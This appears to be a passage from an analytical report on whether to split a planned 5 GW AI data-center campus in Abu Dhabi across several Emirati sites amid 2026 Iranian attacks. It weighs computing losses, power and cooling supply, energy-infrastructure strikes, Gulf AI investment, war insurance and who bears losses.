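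| Use | Likely cost of splitting the campus |
|---|---|
| Inference | Less than 1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Small, if most of the work is producing attempts |
| Training a model that fits on one site | None |
| Training one model at several sites, with fast dedicated fiber | Up to about 5% more time |
| Training one model at several sites, with infrequent synchronization | Between nothing and about a third of the computing |

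If 80% of the network did inference at a loss of 1%, and the other 20% trained models across several sites at a loss of 5%, the total loss would be 1.8%, or 90 MW out of 5 GW. That is slightly less than the capacity of one of the campus's buildings.

### The smallest useful site

An inference site could in principle be as small as one rack, but giving a few racks their own grid connection, staff and air defenses would be too expensive. Lorica considers replacing a 1 GW campus with forty 25 MW sites and finds that inference would be the best use for them.

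One 100 MW building could train specialized models or adapt a larger one. Microsoft's Atlanta site could complete 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). By Epoch AI's figures, each of the first two buildings near Abu Dhabi would have about 126,000 H100-equivalents and about a quarter of the Atlanta site's speed, enough for five or six such runs a month. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is small by current standards.

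The largest models need bigger sites. If companies split a training run of more than 10 GW, Epoch AI expects each site to have between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. The smallest site in its hypothetical network has 300 MW. At smaller sites, the links to other sites would take up a larger share of the computers' network connections. By Epoch AI's figures, a 100 MW site would have about 15,000 terabits per second of external connections, and two links of 6,000 terabits per second each would use most of that.

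A minimum of about 100 MW seems reasonable for a site that has to do both training and inference. Forty sites of that size could hold the 4 GW that may leave Abu Dhabi, and they would do inference well. But a company training a very large model would be better off with four sites of 1 GW.

### Cables as points of failure

If the sites synchronize at every step, a broken link between them can stop the whole training run. Connecting the sites in a ring gives some protection. After one cut, data can still travel the other way around, though more slowly, but a second cut divides the ring in two.

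If sites synchronize infrequently, a broken link is less serious because a site that loses contact can keep training on its own for a while, though this depends on the version of the training method. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the original method's exchange as "brittle" when sites are slow or connections fail. Google DeepMind's decoupled version addresses this weakness. Broken links affect inference least, because a site can keep answering users as long as it has one working route to them.

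A buried cable is hard for a drone to hit, and crews can usually repair a break on land within days. The equipment above ground is easier to hit. Long cables need amplifiers roughly every 80 to 100 kilometers, usually in small huts, so a 250-kilometer link would have two or three. Two cables that pass through the same hut can fail together, so a backup cable needs its own route.

Splitting the campus does not add to the risk from damage to the undersea cables that connect the UAE with other continents. Traffic between Emirati sites would travel over land, and a single campus would need the same cables to reach customers abroad. In September 2025, cuts to several cables in the Red Sea slowed internet traffic in the UAE, and Microsoft warned its cloud customers of longer delays. Repairs at sea often take weeks, and would take longer in the Strait of Hormuz while Iran is laying mines there.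 Some cables reach the UAE at Fujairah, outside the strait, and traffic can also leave overland through Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Text answers need very little of this capacity. A billion 1,000-word answers a day would average about 0.6 gigabits per second, while MAREA, a modern transatlantic cable, can carry 200,000 gigabits per second. One surviving cable could easily carry the text, though video would need far more capacity and all the country's other traffic would have to share the cable.

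## Is there enough power and cooling?

Splitting the campus reduces computing performance only slightly, but every site needs steady electricity and cooling. The planned power plants should be enough for the first gigawatt. Supply for the other four depends largely on plants that are still in planning.

### How much electricity the campus would use

The campus would use 43.8 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity a year if it ran constantly at 5 gigawatts. That is 25% of the UAE's 2025 consumption, which the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated at about 173 TWh, as quoted in Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026). *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) also reports that the campus could use a quarter of current demand.

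The national total looks about right. The Barakah nuclear plant can produce around 40 TWh a year, 20% to 25% of the country's supply, which implies 160 to 200 TWh nationally. Demand in Dubai alone was 59.6 TWh in 2024, according to official figures in DEWA's *Dubai's Energy Demand Increases in 2024 Due to Population Growth* (2025). The campus would use nearly three-quarters of that amount.

The estimate of a quarter of national demand assumes that 5 GW is the total power of the buildings. If 5 GW is only the power for the IT equipment, cooling and electrical losses add to it. The press release *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (IT Business Net, 2026) adds 18% for these, which gives 5.9 GW and 51.7 TWh a year, about 30% of national demand. Both estimates are upper limits, because no data center runs at full load all year. At an average load of 70%, the 51.7 TWh falls to 36 TWh,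 about a fifth of national demand.

Wood Mackenzie seems to have left most of the campus out of its forecast. It expects all the data centers in the UAE to use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from 3 TWh in 2025. The campus's first gigawatt alone would use 8.8 TWh a year at full load.

Power companies also have to plan for the hottest days, when air conditioning pushes demand to its peak and data centers need the most cooling. Before the campus existed, Abu Dhabi's state power buyer, EWEC, forecast that peak load would grow from 16.4 GW in 2022 to 21.6 GW in 2029, MEES reported. The campus would roughly double that growth. Twelve days after the two presidents unveiled it, the Emirati energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, called data centers' power demand "overwhelming", "even for a country like us", according to Argus Media's *UAE warns of power crunch as data-demand soars* (2025).

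The two finished buildings are a much smaller problem. Their 200 MW is about 1% of Abu Dhabi's 2022 peak.

### Where the electricity would come from

The original plan named nuclear, solar and gas power. The main plants are these:

| Plant | Capacity | Steady output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah, nuclear | 5.6 GW | About 4.6 GW on average | Running, with existing customers |
| Masdar and EWEC, solar with batteries | 5.2 GW of panels, 19 GWh of batteries | 1 GW | Due in 2027 |
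| Al Dhafra, gas | 1 GW | Up to 1 GW | Under construction |
| Al Nouf, gas | Up to 3.3 GW | Up to 3.3 GW | Planned |

Barakah's four reactors already supply homes and businesses. If the campus takes some of their output, another plant has to replace it, so the additional electricity must come from solar and gas.

Masdar, the state's renewable energy developer, is building the solar plant with EWEC. It will cost $6.1 billion, and work on the site began in October 2025, according to PV Tech, a solar industry publication. The project needs more than five times as much solar capacity as the load it serves because the sun shines for only part of the day:

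1. A constant load of 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day.
2. If desert panels produce the equivalent of 5.5 hours at full output each day, 5.2 GW of panels produce 28.6 GWh.
3. Suppose the panels run the load directly for nine hours, using 9 GWh. The batteries must then deliver 15 GWh over the other 15 hours.
4. Batteries lose a little over a tenth of what goes into them, so they need about 17 GWh to deliver 15.
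5. The total is 26 GWh, which leaves 2.6 GWh to spare for dust and clouds.

Running all 5 GW this way would take 26 GW of panels and 95 GWh of batteries, and cost about $30 billion. The whole country had 6.8 GW of renewable capacity at the end of 2024, according to *UAE's clean energy capacity to exceed 22GW by 2031* (Rahman, 2025). In May, Masdar and EWEC signed a framework agreement for 30 GW of solar panels and 8 GW of batteries across the UAE. If all those panels are built, there would be enough for the data center, but the rest of the country will want some of the electricity.

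The gas plant at Al Dhafra is further along. TAQA and EWEC said the plant would cost 3.6 billion dirhams (about $980 million) and supply data centers under a 24-year contract. They completed the financing in December 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Taqa, EWEC announce financial closing for 1GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* (2025).

TAQA and EWEC say that the gas plant will support the solar project. If the gas plant has to fill in during a long dust storm, the two projects together can guarantee less than 2 GW. Both also predate the campus, so they can't simply be counted as new supply for it. The UAE President's website (2025) announced the solar project in January 2025, and TAQA signed its gas contract that April, a month before the presidents' ceremony.

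Al Nouf's nominal capacity could cover most of the remaining demand, but it also has to meet growing demand from the rest of Abu Dhabi. EWEC has said it will need 9.3 GW of additional gas capacity by 2030, some of it from keeping existing plants open longer. Those extensions preserve capacity the country would otherwise lose, so they provide little power for new customers.

The UAE is more likely than most countries to build the rest in time. EWEC forecasts demand, chooses the plants and buys their output, and state companies own much of the system. Karen Young of Columbia University told MEED that this lets the UAE scale up in a way that would be hard to match in other markets.

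### What changes with several sites

Each new site needs a substation and preferably two power lines on separate routes. The Barakah nuclear plant is in the far west, at the opposite end of the country from the possible mountain sites. A 250-kilometer line would cost $375 million, assuming $1.5 million per kilometer. That is about 2.5% of the price of a 400 MW data center, so the lines are affordable, though they take time to build.

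TAQA is already extending the Abu Dhabi grid to connect new plants with new customers. Sharif Al Olama, an undersecretary at the energy ministry, said in September that the government was strengthening interconnection projects, according to Al Bayan's *القدرة الإنتاجية للطاقة المتجددة تقفز 63 ضعفاً* (2026). He may have meant links with neighboring countries as well as lines between emirates.

Developers would also have to deal with more than one utility. EWEC buys power for Abu Dhabi, DEWA runs the Dubai system, and Etihad Water and Electricity serves the northern emirates, including Ajman, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. The UAE chapter of *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (Hundt, Feldman et al., 2026) describes the country's implementation of energy policy as "highly emirate-specific". Abu Dhabi and Dubai have established ways of buying electricity from large private plants,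 while the northern emirates have used such arrangements only in exceptional cases. EWEC already supplies some power beyond Abu Dhabi, which should make a site in the north easier to arrange.

Several smaller sites would disrupt the grid less if one were suddenly disconnected. If a fault cut off a 5 GW campus, power stations would suddenly be producing 5 GW too much, nearly a third of Abu Dhabi's 2022 peak. Losing a 400 MW site would leave a surplus of only 400 MW.

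Sites in seven emirates could still depend on the same reactors and gas network. Only local backup would let them run through a national shortage. A 400 MW site uses 9.6 GWh a day. Diesel generators produce about 4 kWh per liter, so they would burn 2.4 million liters a day, enough to fill nearly 70 large tanker trucks. Backup on this scale is practical for a day or two, which is long enough to repair a damaged power line but not a power station.

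### Cooling and water in the desert

A data center can release its heat by evaporating water or by blowing air over sealed pipes. Evaporation uses less electricity but a lot of water. Evaporating a liter removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing 5 GW of heat this way would take about 180,000 cubic meters of water a day. At an assumed 500 liters per person, that is the daily water use of about 360,000 people.

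The UAE gets most of its drinking water by desalinating seawater. Modern desalination plants use about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic meter, so supplying the whole campus with water would take only about 26 MW. The main drawback of evaporative cooling is that the computers would depend on the desalination plants as well as the power stations. In a water shortage, the government would presumably supply people first.

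Sealed cooling avoids nearly all of this, but it works less well in the Emirati summer, when the air can be hotter than 45 degrees Celsius. Liquid-cooled AI chips can use fairly warm coolant, but outdoor air cannot cool a liquid below the air's temperature, so refrigeration machines have to provide some of the cooling on the hottest afternoons. Epoch AI puts the ratio of total peak power to computer power at 1.2 to 1.4, so a site whose computers draw 5 GW would need 6 to 7 GW at peak.

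Sealed cooling is the better choice for a country at war, even though it needs more electricity. The electricity that evaporative cooling would save matters much less than avoiding a shutdown if a water plant miles away stops.

Splitting the campus would change how each site is cooled. A coastal site could use seawater, although the Gulf gets very warm in summer. A site high in the mountains would have cooler air, since the temperature falls by about 6 degrees Celsius for every 1,000 meters. But roads and power lines are harder to build there, and pumping seawater up would use more electricity.

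### Attacks on the energy supply

The 2026 attacks reached all three parts of the Emirati energy system: gas, oil and nuclear power.

- In mid-March, a drone attack started a fire that shut the Shah gas field, southwest of Abu Dhabi, Argus Media reported. Other drones had damaged at least two crude oil tanks in Fujairah two days earlier.
- The same month, an attack stopped Habshan, the country's main gas processing complex. It was supplying the domestic network again by 24 March, according to bne IntelliNews' *ADNOC restarts Habshan gas plant while LNG export disruptions continue* (2026).
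- On 3 April, debris from intercepted weapons started two fires at Habshan, killing one person and stopping production again. The National (2026) reported another incident there five days later.
- On 17 May, a drone hit an electrical generator at Barakah, outside the plant's inner perimeter. One of the four reactors lost its outside power supply and relied on emergency diesel generators for about 24 hours, according to Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). Emirati officials said the drones came from Iraq, but nobody has independently verified who sent them.

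Habshan is the best test of how well the system copes. Its operator, ADNOC Gas, had restored 60% of the site's capacity by May and said it was still meeting domestic demand through the rest of its network. The company expected to reach 80% by the end of the year but had restored 85% by August, according to *Adnoc Gas beats Q2 earning estimates but profits down on war disruption* (Khan, 2026).

The missing 40% was more than three times the gas the campus would need. Habshan can process 6.1 billion cubic feet a day, and efficient gas plants supplying all 5 GW would burn about 0.7 billion, or an eighth of that. If the UAE kept its customers supplied despite losing the 40%, it could probably fuel the campus through similar damage. But the claim that customers stayed supplied comes from the company itself, and exporters had gas to spare because they could not ship it.

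Debris started the fires of 3 April, so a data center operator that counted only the missiles and drones that got through would underestimate the risk to its fuel supply.

Barakah is a more serious weak point because each reactor supplies 1.4 GW. A reactor needs outside power to run its cooling systems safely, so a drone can threaten it by hitting that power supply. Rafael Grossi, the head of the UN's nuclear agency, told the Security Council that attacks on a plant's power supply could raise the risk of a meltdown. The UAE would have to put safety first, so in a long campaign it might shut down reactors and lose up to a quarter of the country's electricity.

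Many Emirati plants produce both electricity and water, so one strike could cut a data center's power and, if the center cools by evaporation, its water. A solar farm is harder to disable because its panels cover a wide area, but its large transformers would be an obvious target.

### The Strait of Hormuz

By May, Iran had effectively kept the Strait of Hormuz closed for more than two months. The UAE could barely export liquefied natural gas from its terminal on Das Island, which left more gas for use at home, including in power stations. The closure didn't block the pipelines that supply those stations from Emirati gas fields.

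A long closure of the strait is less helpful. Some Emirati gas comes out of the ground with oil, so gas output falls if the country has to pump less oil. The UAE also imports gas from Qatar through an undersea pipeline that avoids the strait but starts at Ras Laffan, where Iranian strikes stopped production. In May, Sultan Al Jaber said energy flows would not fully recover before 2027 even if the war ended the next day, according to Argus Media's *Adnoc CEO sees long road back from war disruption* (2026).

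The supply of equipment is more exposed than the supply of gas. Chips are light and valuable enough to fly in, but batteries, turbines and transformers normally arrive by sea, and the main ports of Abu Dhabi and Dubai are inside the Strait of Hormuz. Ships can unload at Fujairah or Khor Fakkan, on the other coast, and trucks can carry the cargo across the country. The solar project's batteries would fill about 3,200 containers, assuming 6 megawatt-hours per container, and trucks could manage that number by highway. A transformer weighing hundreds of tons is much harder to move by road.

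Suppliers are still taking orders. In May, while the strait was blocked, the Chinese manufacturer Sungrow (2026) agreed to supply 7.5 of the project's 19 GWh of batteries. But the contract doesn't guarantee delivery, and the 2027 opening date depends on the batteries arriving.

### Does cheap energy still favor the Gulf?

Soliman wrote on 22 May that widespread, lasting damage to Gulf electricity supplies had not happened. He was right about the scale, although the Barakah strike five days earlier had shown how close the Gulf could come to such damage.

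His claim that Gulf energy is the cheapest anywhere conflicts with GovAI's finding for the United States, but it fits European prices better. The Next Web put industrial electricity in Gulf markets at about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour before the war, compared with 25 to 40 cents in parts of Europe. At those prices, running one gigawatt all year would cost about $960 million in the Gulf and $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion in those parts of Europe.

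The Next Web also reported that Emirati "gas prices" rose 30% for consumers in April. This probably means gasoline, whose price the UAE adjusts every month, so the rise is weak evidence about the cost of running a data center.

New solar power could protect the campus from changes in fuel prices because it needs no fuel. If Masdar's $6.1 billion project earns a 7% annual return over 25 years, its electricity would cost about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, excluding maintenance and replacement batteries. War can still raise the cost of building and insuring such a plant.

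Reliability matters more than a small difference in price. In the Carnegie model, a 100 MW data center earns nearly $200 million a month, so a gigawatt would earn about $65 million a day. Electricity that is 1 cent per kilowatt-hour cheaper would save the owner $88 million a year, but an outage of less than a day and a half would wipe out that saving. Even the 14-cent saving over the cheaper of the European prices is worth only about 19 days of revenue a year.

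Four figures would settle most of the argument:

- the price in the campus's electricity contract, and who pays if fuel costs rise
- the number of hours that large Emirati customers went without power in 2026
- the spare capacity on the hottest day of the year with Habshan at 60% and one Barakah reactor shut down
- the dates on which the new solar and gas plants deliver their first power

If the campus pays about 6 cents per kilowatt-hour and loses power for no more than a day or two a year, energy remains a good reason to choose the UAE over most of Europe, but hardly a reason to choose it over Texas. If attacks cut the power for three weeks a year and local backup can't cover the outages, most of the advantage over Europe disappears too.

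## Are partners and money still coming to the Gulf?

Money is still going into AI projects in the Gulf, but most of it comes from the Gulf states themselves. The American cloud companies that have spoken publicly are keeping their prewar plans and adding little to them. The region's largest projects are still mostly targets that no one is obligated to fund.

### Saudi Arabia

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's $900 billion sovereign wealth fund, set up Humain, the kingdom's main AI company, in May 2025. Humain aims to build 1.9 GW of AI computing by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, and it says the war has not delayed it, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). The country's total data center capacity, for all uses, grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, or less than 100 MW a year. Starting from nothing, Humain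 would have to add about 475 MW a year to reach its 2030 target.

At Epoch AI's prices, 1.9 GW would cost about $72 billion. Humain has arranged or asked for only a small part of that:

- On 8 November it signed loans of up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million) with the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). About $293 million is for GPUs that would use 25 MW. The other $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve up to 1 GW.
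- In September it was planning to raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. The money would help to pay for 250 MW of data centers, and perhaps 1 GW later, with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems. InternetUA's *Компанія із Саудівської Аравії залучить понад $2 млрд на розбудову інфраструктури ШІ* (2026) reported that the fund would combine debt and shares, and that the Saudi market regulator would need two to three months to approve it.

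The two sums total about $3.2 billion, less than 5% of the cost of the 2030 target. The chip loan also looks small for its purpose, since the servers and networks for 25 MW cost $650 million in Epoch AI's model.

The state is financing power connections for forty times as much computing capacity as it is financing chips for. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips. This approach also lets Humain delay buying most of the computers while the war lasts.

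The $2.5 billion fund is a better test of private confidence because outside investors would be putting money into buildings in the kingdom. Humain does not appear to have said how much it has raised. It also plans to list its shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF wants its companies to rely less on the state for money, so Humain is looking for private investors partly because Saudi state money is limited.

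Foreign cloud companies already run data centers in Saudi Arabia. Google opened a cloud region in Dammam in 2023, and Oracle has regions in Jeddah and Riyadh. In February, before the war, Microsoft (2026) said its first Saudi region would be ready for customers from the fourth quarter. At the end of August, it said the region would be available in November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026).

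The region had apparently not opened by 28 November. *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026), by the software company آيفينيكس, reports that Microsoft's list of regions still marked it "coming soon" that day. Microsoft had last updated the list on 22 November, and such lists often change only on the day a region opens. A delay of a few weeks would be weak evidence of the war's effect. It is more significant that Microsoft has kept roughly to its prewar schedule for a site in Dammam, on the Gulf coast close to Bahrain, where Iran hit Amazon's data centers.

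Amazon expected to open its own Saudi region in December, as part of an investment of more than $5.3 billion announced in 2024. It has also said it will provide up to 50 MW by 2028 in the kingdom's first "AI Zone", The Washington Post reported. At Epoch AI's prices, 50 MW would cost about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of the $220 billion that Amazon has committed to infrastructure in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

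### Qatar

Qatar's largest AI plan is a $20 billion partnership between Brookfield, a Canadian investment company, and Qai, an AI company owned by Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Soliman cited it in May as evidence that investors were staying, because Brookfield had confirmed that the partnership would go ahead.

But the $20 billion is for AI infrastructure in other countries as well as Qatar, according to 簡 (2026), in *Brookfield卡達設辦公室 海灣基礎建設投資掀新局*. In November the partners chose a site in northern England, the Drax power station, where they will help to finance a data center of more than 1 GW, according to MEED's *Qatar's Qai backs UK's Drax data centre project* (2026). They will invest £2.5 billion, according to 东方财富网's *布鲁克菲尔德与卡塔尔国家人工智能公司Qai将向Drax的数据中心投资25亿英镑* (2026). At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, that is about $3.3 billion, or a sixth of the $20 billion.

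The signed work inside Qatar is much smaller. MEEZA, a Qatari data center company, has a 444 million riyal (about $122 million) contract to supply 3.6 MW for cloud and AI computing, according to Technical Review Middle East's *Qatar's cloud and AI capacity grows with QAR 444mn MEEZA deal*. The Drax site would be nearly 300 times as large. Gulf Times' *Qai, MEEZA to deliver advanced AI infrastructure services* (2026) reported in October that Qai is also installing GPUs with MEEZA.

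Brookfield is opening an office in Doha that will mainly house its lending business. International investors open such offices to be near the institutions that control or influence deals, according to 簡. The office may therefore reflect interest in Qatari money, and it doesn't show that Brookfield is willing to put computers within range of Iran.

The war has also made Qatar poorer. The March attack on Ras Laffan shut down about 17% of the country's liquefied natural gas export capacity. The estimated loss is $20 billion, as much as the value of the Brookfield partnership, and repairs may take three years.

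### Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain

Microsoft has said it intends to open a cloud region in Kuwait, and it included the country in its September spending plans. In Oman, developers are planning a 45 MW campus at Khazaen Economic City in Barka (Prabhu, 2026, *45MW AI data centre campus planned at Khazaen*). Barka is on the coast outside the Strait of Hormuz, so ships can deliver equipment nearby without passing through the strait.

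Bahrain has lost capacity. Amazon's region there has been offline since April, and Microsoft left the country out of its September plans.

| Country | Running | Signed or being built | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Existing data centers, with two of Amazon's three zones badly damaged | First gigawatt of the campus, with buildings for 200 MW finished | Another 4 GW, probably at several sites |
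| Saudi Arabia | 467 MW of all kinds, early in 2026 | Cloud regions of Microsoft and Amazon; loan for 25 MW of GPUs | 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034; up to 50 MW from Amazon by 2028 |
| Qatar | Microsoft's cloud region | 3.6 MW from MEEZA; Qai's GPUs | Qatar's share of the $20 billion partnership |
| Kuwait | No new AI site | No signed contract | Microsoft's cloud region |
| Oman | No new AI site | No signed contract | 45 MW campus |
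| Bahrain | Amazon's region is offline | No signed contract | Amazon's update in early 2027 |

In every Gulf country, the plans are far larger than the contracts. The UAE is the furthest along because it has finished buildings at a scale its neighbors have only announced.

### What stopped or slowed down

Pure Data Centres, a British developer, halted its investment decisions in the Middle East in the spring and does not appear to have announced resuming them. Other companies are still considering projects but taking longer. Mark Richards, a partner at the law firm BCLP, attributed the slower pace to the risks of working in a region with "some serious threats", according to The Next Web.

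Jacopo Pichelli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data center operators in the region, told The Washington Post that local investors were undeterred. Some international investors were going ahead "almost as intensely as before", he said, while others preferred to wait and see. One large private equity group was looking for Gulf data centers to buy now and sell later at a higher price. Such purchases would show confidence in the region, but buying existing data centers adds no computing capacity.

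No developer appears to have announced moving a Gulf AI project to Asia. In March, Amazon advised customers to move their existing cloud software out of the region, but that advice did not concern construction projects. Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a project, so the lack of public cancellations is weak evidence that there were none.

Soliman thinks the war may even strengthen the case for building in the Gulf instead of Asia, because Asia's advanced economies depend on Gulf oil and gas. The argument has some merit, since a power station in Abu Dhabi still gets local gas when Iran closes the Strait of Hormuz, while one in Japan may lose a shipment. But it applies only to Asian sites that burn imported gas. A data center in India that runs on Indian coal or solar power doesn't need those shipments, and it is much further from Iran.

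### Microsoft's $10 billion

In the spring, Google and Microsoft declined to comment on their plans in the Gulf, and Cisco and Oracle did not respond. Amazon referred reporters to remarks by its cloud chief, Matt Garman, who had spoken of "excitement about investing long term in that region".

Microsoft ended its silence on 23 September, when its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would invest more than $10 billion in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030 (Geo News, *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience*, 2026). He said Microsoft was keeping all its prewar investments and "in fact adding to them". He would not say how much each country or project would get, partly for security reasons. The company also plans to spend more than $400 million on undersea and overland cables in the Middle East.

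The $10 billion includes the $7.9 billion that Microsoft promised the UAE in 2025, according to 钛媒体's *微软计划2030年前向中东投资超100亿美元，加强AI基础设施建设*. That leaves a little over $2 billion for everything else, including the Saudi cloud region that Microsoft was already building. Microsoft may well be adding to its plans, as Smith claims, but the additions are small.

Much of the money will not buy data centers, either, because the total includes operating costs such as salaries. In Microsoft's breakdown from 2025, just over $5.5 billion of the $7.9 billion for the UAE is capital spending. At Epoch AI's prices, $5.5 billion would build about 145 MW, or 3% of the 5 GW campus. Microsoft could use more capacity than that by renting computers that G42 owns, but G42 would have to pay for them first.

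Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*, called Microsoft's plan a vote of confidence in the region, though a "drop in the bucket" of global AI spending. Both descriptions are fair. Microsoft is the only large American cloud company to have put a figure on its plans for the UAE since the war began, and it already had more at stake there than its competitors, including a $1.5 billion share of G42 and a seat on its board. The timing may also have helped, because Iran had largely spared the UAE since May.

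### OpenAI in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI has pulled back from other Stargate sites outside the United States and dropped the name from newer projects, The Washington Post reported in September. It paused its British project because electricity cost too much. It has stayed in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is paying for the first gigawatt.

On 2 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Abu Dhabi's crown prince and signed four agreements, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. They cover government, investment, energy and wider use of AI in the UAE:

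- The Abu Dhabi government is using OpenAI's models to check applications for permits and certificates against its rules, starting with food imports. Officials still make the final decisions.
- Mubadala, one of the emirate's sovereign investors, will use AI to find investments and assess their risks.
- Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, will work with OpenAI for five years to bring its models to government bodies, businesses and schools.
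- Adnoc, the state oil company, will use OpenAI's technology under an agreement that also includes G42, as Gnana (2026), in *Adnoc signs agreement with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI*, reported.

In these agreements, OpenAI is the supplier and Emirati organizations are the main customers, so they show that OpenAI wants to keep selling to the Emirati state, but not that it is willing to risk its own money there.

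The agreements create demand for computers in the UAE. The permit project runs on GPUs inside the country, though probably not at the campus, because Khazna finished the first two buildings there only in December.

Local customers may not need much computing. Epoch AI rates the first 200 MW of the campus at 253,000 H100-equivalents. If the chips ran at a tenth of their peak speed and each AI answer took 100 trillion calculations, they could produce about 500,000 answers a second, or roughly 4,000 a day for each of the UAE's 11 million or so residents. If a task for an AI agent took a hundred times as much computing as an answer, they could still do about 40 tasks a day per resident.

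The full gigawatt will have about eight times that capacity. To fill it, OpenAI will probably have to serve foreign users from Abu Dhabi or train models there, and it could do either in another country. The amount of computing OpenAI moves to the campus will therefore be a better sign of its confidence than the November agreements are.

### What war insurance covers

Ordinary property insurance excludes damage from war, invasion and similar hostilities, usually even if no government has declared war. Insurance for lost income normally follows the same rule, because it pays only when an insured event causes the interruption. If an Iranian drone burned down a data center, an owner with only an ordinary policy would get nothing for the building, the computers or the lost income. The same exclusion would normally apply to damage from the debris of an intercepted missile.

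Some owners buy separate insurance against terrorism. If the policy doesn't cover war, the owner and insurer may dispute whether a state launched the drones that caused the damage. Nobody has independently verified who sent the drones that attacked the Barakah nuclear plant in May, for example.

An owner who wants to avoid that argument needs a policy that covers both, which insurers call political violence insurance. It usually lasts a year, and insurers can raise the price or refuse to renew it. A developer who expects a data center to earn money for twelve years therefore cannot know in advance what the insurance will cost.

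Carnegie cites an estimate that the price of war insurance rose nineteenfold, to about 5% of the insured value. If that price is yearly, fully insuring a 100 MW AI data center would have cost about $10 million a year before the war and $190 million a year after the fighting began. In Carnegie's model, $190 million is about one month's revenue, which would be a heavy cost but one a profitable data center could pay.

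An annual premium of 5% covers an insurer's losses if fewer than one in twenty insured sites are destroyed each year. The March attacks affected only about 1% of ordinary data centers in the Gulf, so the premium looks high for them, but it may not be high for the campus.

Getting enough insurance may be a bigger problem than its price. Insurers limit how much they could lose at any one location, and the 4 GW that may leave the Abu Dhabi site would cost about $150 billion to build. Splitting it into ten sites would reduce the value at each to about $15 billion, which is still a lot to insure in one place but easier for insurers to share. The new plan could therefore make the sites easier to insure even if it didn't reduce the number of drones that got through.

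### Who pays when a drone hits

The loss from an attack falls on whoever owns the damaged property, unless a contract or an insurer shifts it to someone else. If a fire destroyed a 100 MW data center, and nobody had war insurance, the losses at Epoch AI's prices would be roughly as follows:

| Who owns what | Loss to the Gulf state | Loss to the foreign company |
|---|---|---|
| The state owns the building and the computers | Up to $3.8 billion, plus lost rent | The use of the computers |
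| The state owns the building, and the company owns the computers | Up to $1.2 billion, plus lost rent | $2.6 billion, plus their use |
| The company owns both | Little directly | Up to $3.8 billion, plus lost revenue |

The true figures would be slightly lower because the land would survive. The lost rent depends on the contract. Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses one or both sides from obligations that an event such as a war makes impossible to meet. If the clause covers the rent, the tenant can stop paying and rent computers elsewhere, while the state still has to repay any loans on the building. If the tenant has to keep paying during an outage, it shares much more of the risk.

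The first gigawatt of the campus seems close to the arrangement in the first row of the table, as do many of the other Gulf agreements that Soliman describes. This arrangement attracts American companies, but they have little to lose as tenants, so their presence is poor evidence that they consider the Gulf safe.

A government could also offer to cover the foreign company's losses itself. A company with its own chips in Abu Dhabi would then be in much the same position as a tenant of G42. The promise would not reduce the total loss, and if an attack damaged several sites, the state would have to pay for all of them at once.

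### Gulf money in American AI companies

The Gulf states also invest in the companies they hope to attract. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment firm, raised $49 billion in July for one of the largest funds ever dedicated to AI deals. According to The Washington Post, state-backed investors from the region are significant backers of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, and this makes it harder for AI companies to break ties with the Gulf.

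Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said its planned $10 billion venture capital fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers for part of their computing or to employ staff in the kingdom, according to Hancock. A company could qualify by opening an office there, so the fund will not necessarily bring Humain any data center tenants.

Emirati investors can also influence AI companies without a written condition. These companies need to raise money repeatedly, and one that left Abu Dhabi after a drone attack might find Emirati investors less willing to invest the next time. This pressure is strongest when other investors are short of money. It gives a company a reason to keep some computers in the Gulf, but a modest site might satisfy its investors as well as a one-gigawatt site would.

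The investments also give Gulf funds a reason not to push OpenAI too hard to build in the Gulf. If OpenAI lost its most important computers in an attack, its shareholders would lose money, including those in Abu Dhabi. MGX has also invested in the American Stargate project, so it can profit from OpenAI's growth wherever the computers are. As a shareholder, MGX should want OpenAI to build wherever it is cheapest and safest, even though the Emirati state wants the computers in the UAE.

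No published condition ties a Gulf investment in OpenAI to the campus. Gulf money probably helps to explain why OpenAI has stayed on good terms with Abu Dhabi while leaving other countries, but it does not explain why any company would build gigawatts of data center capacity there.

Hancock reports that G42 has held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake, partly to secure its supply of American chips. A buyer would own a large share of the buildings and computers in Abu Dhabi and would lose a great deal if Iran hit them. A completed sale would therefore be much stronger evidence of private confidence than any of the agreements American companies have signed in the UAE since the war began.

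### How far state money can go

The UAE can finish the first gigawatt with state money. It could probably afford the other four as well, but would then own another $150 billion of data centers without knowing who would use them. Saudi Arabia is less able to do the same, because its Public Investment Fund is already asking its companies to find money elsewhere.
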